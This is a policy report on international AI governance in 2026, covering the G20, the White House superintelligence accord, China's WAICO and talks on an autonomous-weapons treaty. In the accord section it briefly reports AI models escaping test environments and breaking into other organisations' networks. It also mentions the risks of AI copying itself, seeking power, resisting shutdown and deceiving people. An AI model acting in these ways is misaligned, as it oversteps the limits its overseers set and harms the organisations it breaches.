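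IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as saying "we had all 20 countries agree". Britain and China therefore also accepted the sovereignty wording, which an American negotiator can quote back to Burnham in 2027.

Under the Carolina Principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where they can, and write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They should also consider what people lose by adopting a technology late or not at all. In their statement, the ministers said consumers would determine through free competition "which AI models best meet their needs". That may work for choosing a writing assistant, but a customer cannot tell whether a model would help someone else build a biological weapon.

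Britain could still use the Chapel Hill texts. Neither is binding, and the sentence on sovereignty does not stop governments from choosing to make the same rules. The exception for new problems may be even more useful. Kratsios gave the example of commercial drones, which needed new rules because aviation law was not designed for large-scale drone deliveries. Few countries have a law designed for an AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's network, so British officials could argue that loss of control meets the American test for new regulation.

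The ministers also promised "voluntary international cooperation". An agreement made up of voluntary commitments would fit that phrase, but a treaty with inspections would be much harder to reconcile with what they agreed at Chapel Hill.

### What changed in 2026

At the New Delhi summit in February, the American delegation still rejected global governance outright. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented that rejection as a way to pursue "real AI sovereignty". On this view, a country that wants control over its own AI should buy American technology and build on it rather than hand authority to an international body.

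By May, officials were speaking more openly about shared dangers. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, one told reporters that Washington wanted to "open up a conversation" about AI and consider a channel for it, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Axios also reported that officials increasingly recognised the two countries might need shared rules, even as the United States used export controls to slow China's progress.

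Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed 'Standard' AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no standard guardrails exist, even within the United States, where states have passed a patchwork of laws. Trump used Britain's word, "guardrails", but named no specific limit. Still, he accepted that AI safety was a proper subject for the two leaders, which is hard to reconcile with the view that large-scale risk is an ideological fixation.

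On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, and his administration then drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which it kept secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked him to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. The US government may therefore be getting some of the early access that Britain's AI Security Institute values. But other governments cannot tell how thorough the reviews are, so the framework gives them little reason to trust American models.

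#### Restricting who gets American models

Later in June, leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, held a summit in France. Quartz reported that they debated a quite different kind of limit, a framework under which only trusted allies would have access to American AI systems. The export controls that the Trump administration had already imposed on Anthropic's frontier models were also a prominent topic.

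Export controls are binding law, so the administration is willing to regulate which foreigners may use frontier AI. The controls fit the aim of stopping adversaries from free-riding. They could also improve safety somewhat, because fewer hostile governments and criminals would have access to models that are good at hacking. Burnham has likewise asked developers to concentrate powerful models in the hands of good actors.

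But restricting access does nothing to prevent accidents inside the companies that build the models. It also weakens the offer of sovereignty that Kratsios made in New Delhi, because a country that runs its public services on American models has limited control over them if Washington can decide who counts as an ally. Even Britain's early access to new models through AISI might depend on American export policy as well as on the developers' goodwill.

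### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

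Its title can mislead because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to do so too on the same day. The campaigns to ban superintelligence use the word in its narrower sense. Anyone drafting an international text with American officials will need to settle which meaning applies.

#### What the companies promised

The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits. Companies should monitor their frontier models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during both training and deployment. They should watch for risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again. An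 independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. Mascellino reported that the accord leaves open the possibility of governments later turning the measures into laws or regulations.

These promises are brief, but they cover training as well as release, which the Council of Europe's AI convention mostly does not. The reference to unintended hacking follows from recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. The president put his name to a text about keeping AI systems under control a year after Kratsios dismissed existential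 risk at the Security Council.

There is also much overlap with Burnham's principles of control and independent verification. If American companies already accept outside audits, Britain could ask the G20 to define what the auditors should check and which incidents they should report. Trump would find that easier to accept than new duties written in London.

#### What it leaves out

The accord has no legal force. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

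The accord relies on company boards to act on bad news, which can be hard when a rival is about to release a better model. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken such warnings more seriously, but it might also have worried about OpenAI's market position. Under the accord, a company that overruled its auditors would face no penalty.

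The accord also does not cover military use. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a commentary in Pakistan's Express Tribune, objected that it does not regulate autonomous weapons, such as AI-powered drones. He also thought companies might use the accord as an excuse to cut their loss-making investment. The omission of weapons is unsurprising in a deal with commercial developers, since the Pentagon decides how American forces use AI, but it means the accord could not serve as the American part of an agreement on military-scale risk.

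No Chinese company signed, and the accord gives Beijing no way to check whether the American companies keep their promises. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow its laboratories in return for a promise that is only morally binding on American ones.

### Widening the lead before bargaining

Some American policy experts want an agreement with China eventually but think the United States should increase its lead first. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, made this case before the May summit in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argued for "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls, along with a dialogue limited to AI safety.

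McGuire led policy on AI and China at Joe Biden's National Security Council and worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department during Trump's first term. He now advises from outside government.

He argues that as long as China thinks it can catch up with the United States, it will refuse limits that might stop it from doing so. He puts China about eight months behind and says that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing AI. He cites the only official AI safety dialogue between the two countries, in 2024, when the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

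Chips are the obvious means of pressure because China makes so few good ones. McGuire estimates that it will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them through third countries or renting them through cloud services. They also use American chipmaking technology to produce their own. McGuire thinks the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington closed these routes.

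Beijing would then have reasons to negotiate, because it would fear what American AI could do and would want even modest limits on it. It would also be more likely to comply, McGuire argues, because superior American models could help detect and punish cheating. He rejects waiting for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis to change minds in Beijing. Yvette Cooper also wanted an agreement before a catastrophe, but she wanted negotiations to start now.

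#### Who in government agrees

Mahmood writes that "US policymakers" want to extend the lead by up to two years before negotiating, but does not name any. The administration has publicly adopted only part of this idea. The Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls but does not offer China a deal once the lead is large enough.

The administration has not applied maximum pressure, either. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China, although none had arrived by the May summit, partly because Chinese firms were slow to buy (*How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides did not discuss chip export controls in Beijing, which CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* takes as a sign of how little they said about technology.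 Selling advanced chips to China earns money for an American company and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but it also helps them catch up, which McGuire wants to prevent.

#### Would it work?

McGuire is right that a country rarely accepts limits that would keep it permanently in second place. His account of the 2024 talks also gives reason to doubt that a safety dialogue would quickly produce a serious agreement. But one meeting is weak evidence of China's settled position, especially since the models of 2026 are far more dangerous than those of 2024.

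Time is a bigger problem for McGuire's plan. A lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the country behind makes no progress. Going from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. If China kept advancing at half the American pace, those increases would take 20 and 32 months. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, models would be at least five times as capable before the negotiations he wants could begin, and more likely about thirty times.

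The terms McGuire proposes may also give Beijing too little. Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development, yet he would keep those controls out of the talks. China would be limiting its own AI in return for modest American limits. It might find that attractive if it was badly frightened of American AI, but that fear might also lead it to spend more on its own chips, as it is already doing. Quartz reported that Alibaba had unveiled a new chip, the Zhenwu M890, for training and running models.

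It is also unclear why the United States would accept limits once it was two years ahead. An administration that opposes slowing American developers when their lead is eight months would see even less need to do so when it is 24. The next president might think differently, but Beijing could not count on that.

A larger lead can improve safety by giving developers time to test risky models. A developer two years ahead can delay a model for six months and keep its lead, but a delay that long may be too risky for a developer only two months ahead. The United States would still have to choose to give up some of its lead for the sake of caution. American companies also compete with one another, so a national lead over China would not by itself give any of them more time.

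### Dissent at home

Some of the companies that signed the accord are less satisfied with it than the administration is. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", Basu reported. Zuckerberg used the same words. Mahmood notes that the heads of several leading laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, had called in September for slower frontier development, but none of them wanted to slow down alone. Their reluctance is an argument for common rules, which would let each company slow down without losing ground to the others.

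Amodei still wants America to win. After the White House meeting, he said everyone needed to work together to "win safely", Duball reported. He disagrees with the administration mostly about how fast to go and how much the government should do.

Other critics want an international agreement now. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an agreement between countries to slow AI down. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation at home, along with fundamental changes to the AI race, which he thinks is making developers careless.

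Congress has been divided. Democratic lawmakers objected to letting Chinese firms buy American AI chips, a position closer to McGuire's than to the president's. On domestic rules, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told reporters that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the solutions a House task force had proposed, and that consensus remained "elusive". The speed of AI progress is a fair reason to keep technical details out of law, but a weaker reason to have no federal law, since Congress could require audits and let an agency update the tests.

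Trump has responded to calls for more regulation by saying that outsiders would struggle to inspect models because "they're very complex". He expects companies to police themselves, and said that when people use AI for harm, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA will "nab them". Law enforcement can deter criminals who use AI, but it offers much less protection against attacks by AI agents that nobody told to attack, the kind of incident that brought the companies to the White House.

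Despite the progress he had made with Xi, Trump rejected calls to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety days after the signing, as The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). That same week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Yet in November he agreed with Xi that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. Trump seems more willing to make a narrow bargain with Xi than to accept a general principle of cooperation, so Britain may do better to propose specific measures to him.

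## The Chinese position: global rules through the UN and a new AI organisation

China calls for global rules on AI far more readily than the United States does. Its officials argue that AI must stay under human control and that no single country or company can govern it. They want the United Nations to be the main place for making rules, and they want developing countries to share in both the rule-making and the benefits of AI. Since 2023 China has put forward an initiative, an action plan and a new international organisation in Shanghai. None of these would limit how capable a model a Chinese laboratory may build, or bind the Chinese armed forces.

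### Beijing's case

China's president made the case most fully, eleven days after Yvette Cooper's essay. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "always under human control", and he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", all positions a British minister could also have taken.

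Xi then asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", by which Chinese officials usually mean American restrictions on technology. China wants to negotiate safety and access to technology together, while the United States prefers to keep them separate.

In September, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about American technology executives who wanted to slow AI development. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions by itself, and he called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, according to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Guo also wanted stronger safeguards against AI getting out of control, but in Xinhua's account he did not say whether China would slow down too.

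The UN suits China well. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and on AI they have mostly sided with Beijing, as in February's vote on the scientific panel. China also has a veto in the Security Council, the one UN body that can impose binding measures on every member. China can therefore promote UN rules with little risk that the UN will force any on it.

In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed a larger role for the United States. He said that China and the United States have both the ability and the responsibility to govern AI well together, and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is closer to the British proposal than anything in Xi's speech. It also fits poorly with the promise to developing countries,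 because they would have little say in rules drafted by two governments. Wang was speaking to an Asia Society trustee and a New York Times columnist, so his remarks did not commit China to anything. But Beijing had already agreed to a dialogue on AI with Donald Trump, and Wang's remarks suggest that Beijing sees talks with Washington as compatible with the UN route.

### From an initiative to an organisation

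Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a day after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Its main institutional proposal was talks within the UN to "establish an international institution to govern AI", as quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The institute, known as MIRI, is an American organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

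The initiative did not define that institution's powers. It asked developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that others could review and trace, and it favoured testing models according to their level of risk. It called on large countries to be prudent about military AI but specified no limit. It also opposed both the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Beijing's worries about political stability and its complaints about chips were therefore part of its position from the start.

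In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. It passed by consensus, with American support. China has not won as much support on AI safety.

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI action plan about winning, China published one that was largely about sharing. The Chinese plan, available in English in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building clean power, networks and data centres faster, setting common standards for computing power, and creating an open-source community that crosses borders. Poorer countries would get help to develop AI suited to their own conditions.

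The plan's safety passage contains more than most foreign coverage suggested. China proposed a widely recognised safety framework, a system for testing and evaluating risks, information sharing about threats, and emergency response. Blaise Metreweli asked China for much the same in December 2026. However, the Chinese plan sets no deadlines and assigns no specific duties to governments or companies.

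The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on the day the plan came out. Wang promoted it again in June 2026 at the launch of a government white paper on global governance. Quartz noted that he invited every country to join while the G7 was meeting in France without China. The timing was good for Wang because the G7 was discussing who should get American models.

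### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing.

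#### Who has joined

The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos also signed. Eight more governments followed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

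Some of these countries are close partners of Beijing, but Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam guard their independence and also work with Washington. The United States has not joined. China also does not speak for the whole developing world. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI by nine members of that Eurasian security group, all of which have also signed the WAICO agreement. India, the group's tenth member, is missing from the declaration. India hosted its own AI summit in February and has no obvious reason to accept Chinese leadership on AI.

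#### Whether it exists yet

Xi said on 17 July that WAICO had "come into being". Two days later, the Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) described the agreement more cautiously, as a foundation for the organisation's formal establishment. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, Guo announced that China was the first country to do so, and still spoke of preparing the organisation and getting it to operate (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

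In November WAICO had a signed agreement, a seat and 38 founding members, but it had not yet started work. China has nonetheless ratified the WAICO agreement, while neither Britain nor the United States had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention by late October. But the convention obliges governments to control certain risks, whereas the WAICO agreement sets up an organisation.

#### What it could do

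The agreement covers WAICO's purposes, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. 孙 and 周 report that WAICO's first priority will be building AI capacity in developing countries through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's existing goals. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, the post-Soviet states' communications body, also lists harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together.

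These descriptions give WAICO no power to inspect a laboratory, block a model or penalise a member. 孙 and 周 pass on an assurance that joining will not place "unnecessary" limits on any country's AI development. A government that feared losing control of AI could still call some limits necessary, but the assurance was plainly meant to attract members who want more AI.

According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute expects WAICO to coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models and to help them respond to cross-border AI attacks. The institute also expects a fund for training and computing infrastructure. Official accounts do not mention these functions, so they are better read as one institute's hopes. If WAICO did agree on risk classes, Britain would have a strong reason to want AISI's standards and WAICO's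 to match.

The technical standards could matter even if nobody enforces them. A ministry that builds its data centre and public services to specifications drafted in Shanghai will find Chinese chips and models easier to install than American ones. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, links the organisation to Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure.

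Caixin Global also notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system, which is awkward for a government that calls the UN the main channel. Chinese officials answer that it will support the UN. Guterres was supportive, calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the 2023 text proposed talks within the UN framework on an institution to govern AI, whereas the organisation China created three years later is for cooperation on AI. It is based in Shanghai, and China was the first to ratify its agreement.

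### Why Beijing wants this

#### Standing with the Global South

Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In Shanghai he promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with six regional groupings, including the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

Some governments want what China is offering. Caixin Global reported that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the same conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and that Kazakhstan's president offered to host a WAICO regional office. China gains support at the UN and customers for its companies, and it can present the American approach as a closed club.

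China's offer of training places is small, though. Split evenly among the roughly 130 countries in the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN, it would give each country seven or eight places a year. Free models are probably worth more to them. Chinese companies let people download many of their models at no cost, while American companies mostly charge for access.

#### Resistance to export controls

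Chinese officials object to export controls in almost every major statement on AI. At the June launch of the white paper, Zhao Haibing, a senior economic planner, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development", Quartz reported. Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst at the Shanghai conference who read Xi's speech the same way: "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology."

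A global principle against such controls would make them look illegitimate to countries that might otherwise help enforce them, though it would not oblige Washington to sell anything. China asks other countries to keep their technology open, but it is also preparing for them to refuse. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "uphold self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

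#### Party rule and stability

The evidence that Chinese leaders think AI could threaten the Communist Party has to come from what the party regulates, because none of them says so in public. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which produces text and images, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A company needs a security assessment if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In May 2023, the party's National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, also called for better governance of AI security.

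Xi raised an international version of this concern in his Shanghai speech. He said that AI should not erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries" and that its values should reflect those that humanity shares. A model trained abroad reflects its developers' assumptions about politics and history, and a government that censors its own internet has good reason to worry about a chatbot that millions of people consult in private.

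The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use "controllable" to describe both a model that people can switch off and one that stays within political limits. If China signed Andy Burnham's principle that humans must always control AI, it could cite its censorship rules as compliance. British negotiators would need to define loss of control in technical terms, such as a system copying itself to outside computers or resisting being shut down.

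### Is the concern real?

Sceptics think China's proposals are diplomacy that requires it to give up little. The Shanghai speech supports this view, because Xi mentioned loss of control once and every specific pledge was about spreading AI. WAICO comes with an assurance against unnecessary limits. Chris McGuire would also cite the 2024 safety talks, where Chinese diplomats complained about chips.

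The sceptics' best evidence comes from China's military plans. At the party congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces, and no Chinese proposal on AI governance would slow that work. China has accepted that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and it has a position on autonomous weapons, but neither limits its armed forces much in practice. However, the White House accord and Burnham's principles also leave out military use, so the omission hardly sets China apart.

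MIRI makes the opposite case by collecting statements from Chinese officials and scientists. In July 2023, before the Global AI Governance Initiative existed, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". Chinese warnings have been consistent for more than three years, through several changes in relations with Washington, so Beijing did not invent them for the G20.

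Prominent Chinese scientists go further. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Both are among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to AISI, as is Xue Lan, who has called existing agreements on AI fragmented. Beijing has put worried people in visible positions, but it is unclear whether they can delay a commercial release.

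MIRI's memo is advocacy, and its selection of quotations favours its case. It quotes Xi's line about keeping AI under human control but leaves out the next sentence of the speech, in which he objected to overstretching national security. Statements are also weak evidence of a government's intentions, since a government that wanted only the diplomatic credit would make the same ones.

China's domestic rules are better evidence because complying with them takes Chinese companies money and time. The generative AI rules require developers to pass official checks before launching services to the public, which British and American law does not generally require. Since January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law has also committed the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks (王 and 邢, 2025, *网络安全法完成修改*). In the same provision, the state also promises to support research, training data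 and computing power.

China still relies mainly on advice, however, to address loss of control. The first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, listed the possibility that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Chinese authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It updates the classification of risks and recommends technical countermeasures and ways to govern AI, according to Guo's summary in Xinhua. Such recommendations can influence Chinese companies, because few want to displease their regulator, but ignoring them is not illegal. The 2023 rules are binding, but they do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they do not cover the stage at which recursive self-improvement would happen.

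Beijing's strictest AI rules target political speech, the danger it knows best, while it has so far treated runaway AI as a matter for experts. This fits a government that is concerned about runaway AI but cares more about stability and catching up with the United States. Xi showed the same tension in his speech when he encouraged open source and also promised permanent human control, which open-weight models make very hard to guarantee.

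Britain can negotiate without knowing what Xi privately believes. China's 2025 action plan already proposes risk testing, shared information about threats and emergency response, so Burnham could ask Beijing to apply those measures to its own most advanced laboratories, including their unreleased models. China would then have to accept a real burden or reject its own proposals.

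## Other governments: binding limits on weapons, nuclear command and superintelligence

Some governments and politicians think a voluntary compact like the one Andy Burnham has proposed would be too weak, and they want legal limits instead. Most of them want those limits to cover armed forces, which the British, American and Chinese proposals largely leave out. About half the world's governments support or would consider a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than a hundred have voted to demand human control over nuclear weapons, and some politicians want to ban superintelligence.

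### A treaty on autonomous weapons

An autonomous anti-tank drone might circle over a few square kilometres, compare its camera images with stored images of tanks, and dive at the first match without further orders. The soldiers who launched it would know roughly where it was going but not which vehicle it would hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that these weapons already exist and are spreading fast.

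#### What it would ban and what it would regulate

The ICRC and the UN want to prohibit two types of autonomous weapon, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The first is weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, for instance because the software keeps learning after launch. Banning these would mostly restate existing law, which forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a military target.

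The second prohibition, on weapons that target people, would change the law much more. Soldiers must not attack an enemy who is surrendering or badly wounded, but a sensor that recognises a human shape may not recognise either condition. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds, and one of its experts told journalists that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

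All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, but rules would keep them under human control, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots explains in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. A navy could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but it might have to limit where and for how long the gun operates, and keep a sailor ready to switch it off. So the treaty would leave armies with many of the autonomous weapons they most want.

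The treaty would leave a large gap because it would not cover AI that recommends targets to a person, who then approves the strike. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, mentions media investigations that found the US military aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If a hundred officers shared that work, each would have six minutes per target. They would satisfy a rule that a human must decide, but might have time to check very little.

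#### How one state can block it

Governments have discussed the treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 agreement restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols, and each party chooses which protocols to join. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one party can stop a negotiation from starting.

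The rule's advantage is that it keeps the countries that build the weapons in the talks. Britain wants the same for its compact. But those countries also decide how strong the text can be. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join it. It may have objected anyway because a treaty sets a standard that affects even countries outside it, for example when their allies or suppliers join.

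In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without saying whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate based on the draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

ThePrint reported in March that the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". A strict government could read that as requiring a person to approve each attack, while another could say its officers exercised judgement when they programmed the weapon.

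In September 2026 the experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for human control. Campaigners complained that it did not deal properly with weapons designed to strike people, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had spent the week weakening it (World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*). The text therefore fell short on the prohibition that would change the law most.

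#### The votes in the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and a very large majority of members support action on autonomous weapons. The table shows the Assembly's votes on three AI resolutions on 1 December 2025, taken from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
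|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Not against |

Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has changed little since the first one in 2023. That year, 164 countries voted for it in the Assembly's disarmament committee, with Russia against and China abstaining, according to the United Nations record. The committee's yes votes fell to 161 in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), then rose to 163 in autumn 2026 (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

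The United States did not vote no or abstain in 2023, but by 2025 it had joined Russia in voting against. Its vote on military AI also changed, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. American diplomats said the 2025 text risked "creating a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The text mainly arranged three days of talks. If Washington saw a threat of centralised control in that, it will probably scrutinise anything Burnham proposes.

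These votes overstate the support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations". A government could support that without promising to accept any limit. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted far fewer countries, 98, that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

#### The New York forum

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons at once. They said in a joint statement, quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

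Ministers took up the call in New York on 23 September, at a forum sponsored by the governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. The ICRC, the UN human rights office and two private groups also sponsored it. One of the private groups was the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that the CCW's review conference in November "must now decide to begin negotiations", according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

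Meinl-Reisinger asked for negotiations in a body whose members include the United States, Russia and China. Yvette Cooper's request was similar in that respect, but Meinl-Reisinger wanted binding law, which Cooper did not specify.

Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, wanted rules that preserve human control "while assuring states that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests". Nigeria is fighting armed groups at home, and Musa pointed out that the technology is spreading beyond a few advanced countries. An army that expects insurgents to use cheap autonomous drones has a practical reason to want controls on them, but it will also want to keep its own defences.

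#### The November conference

On 22 October, 50 countries led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, to produce a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Britain did not join them.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the mandate weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the drafting is detailed and fits what news agencies reported.

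Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

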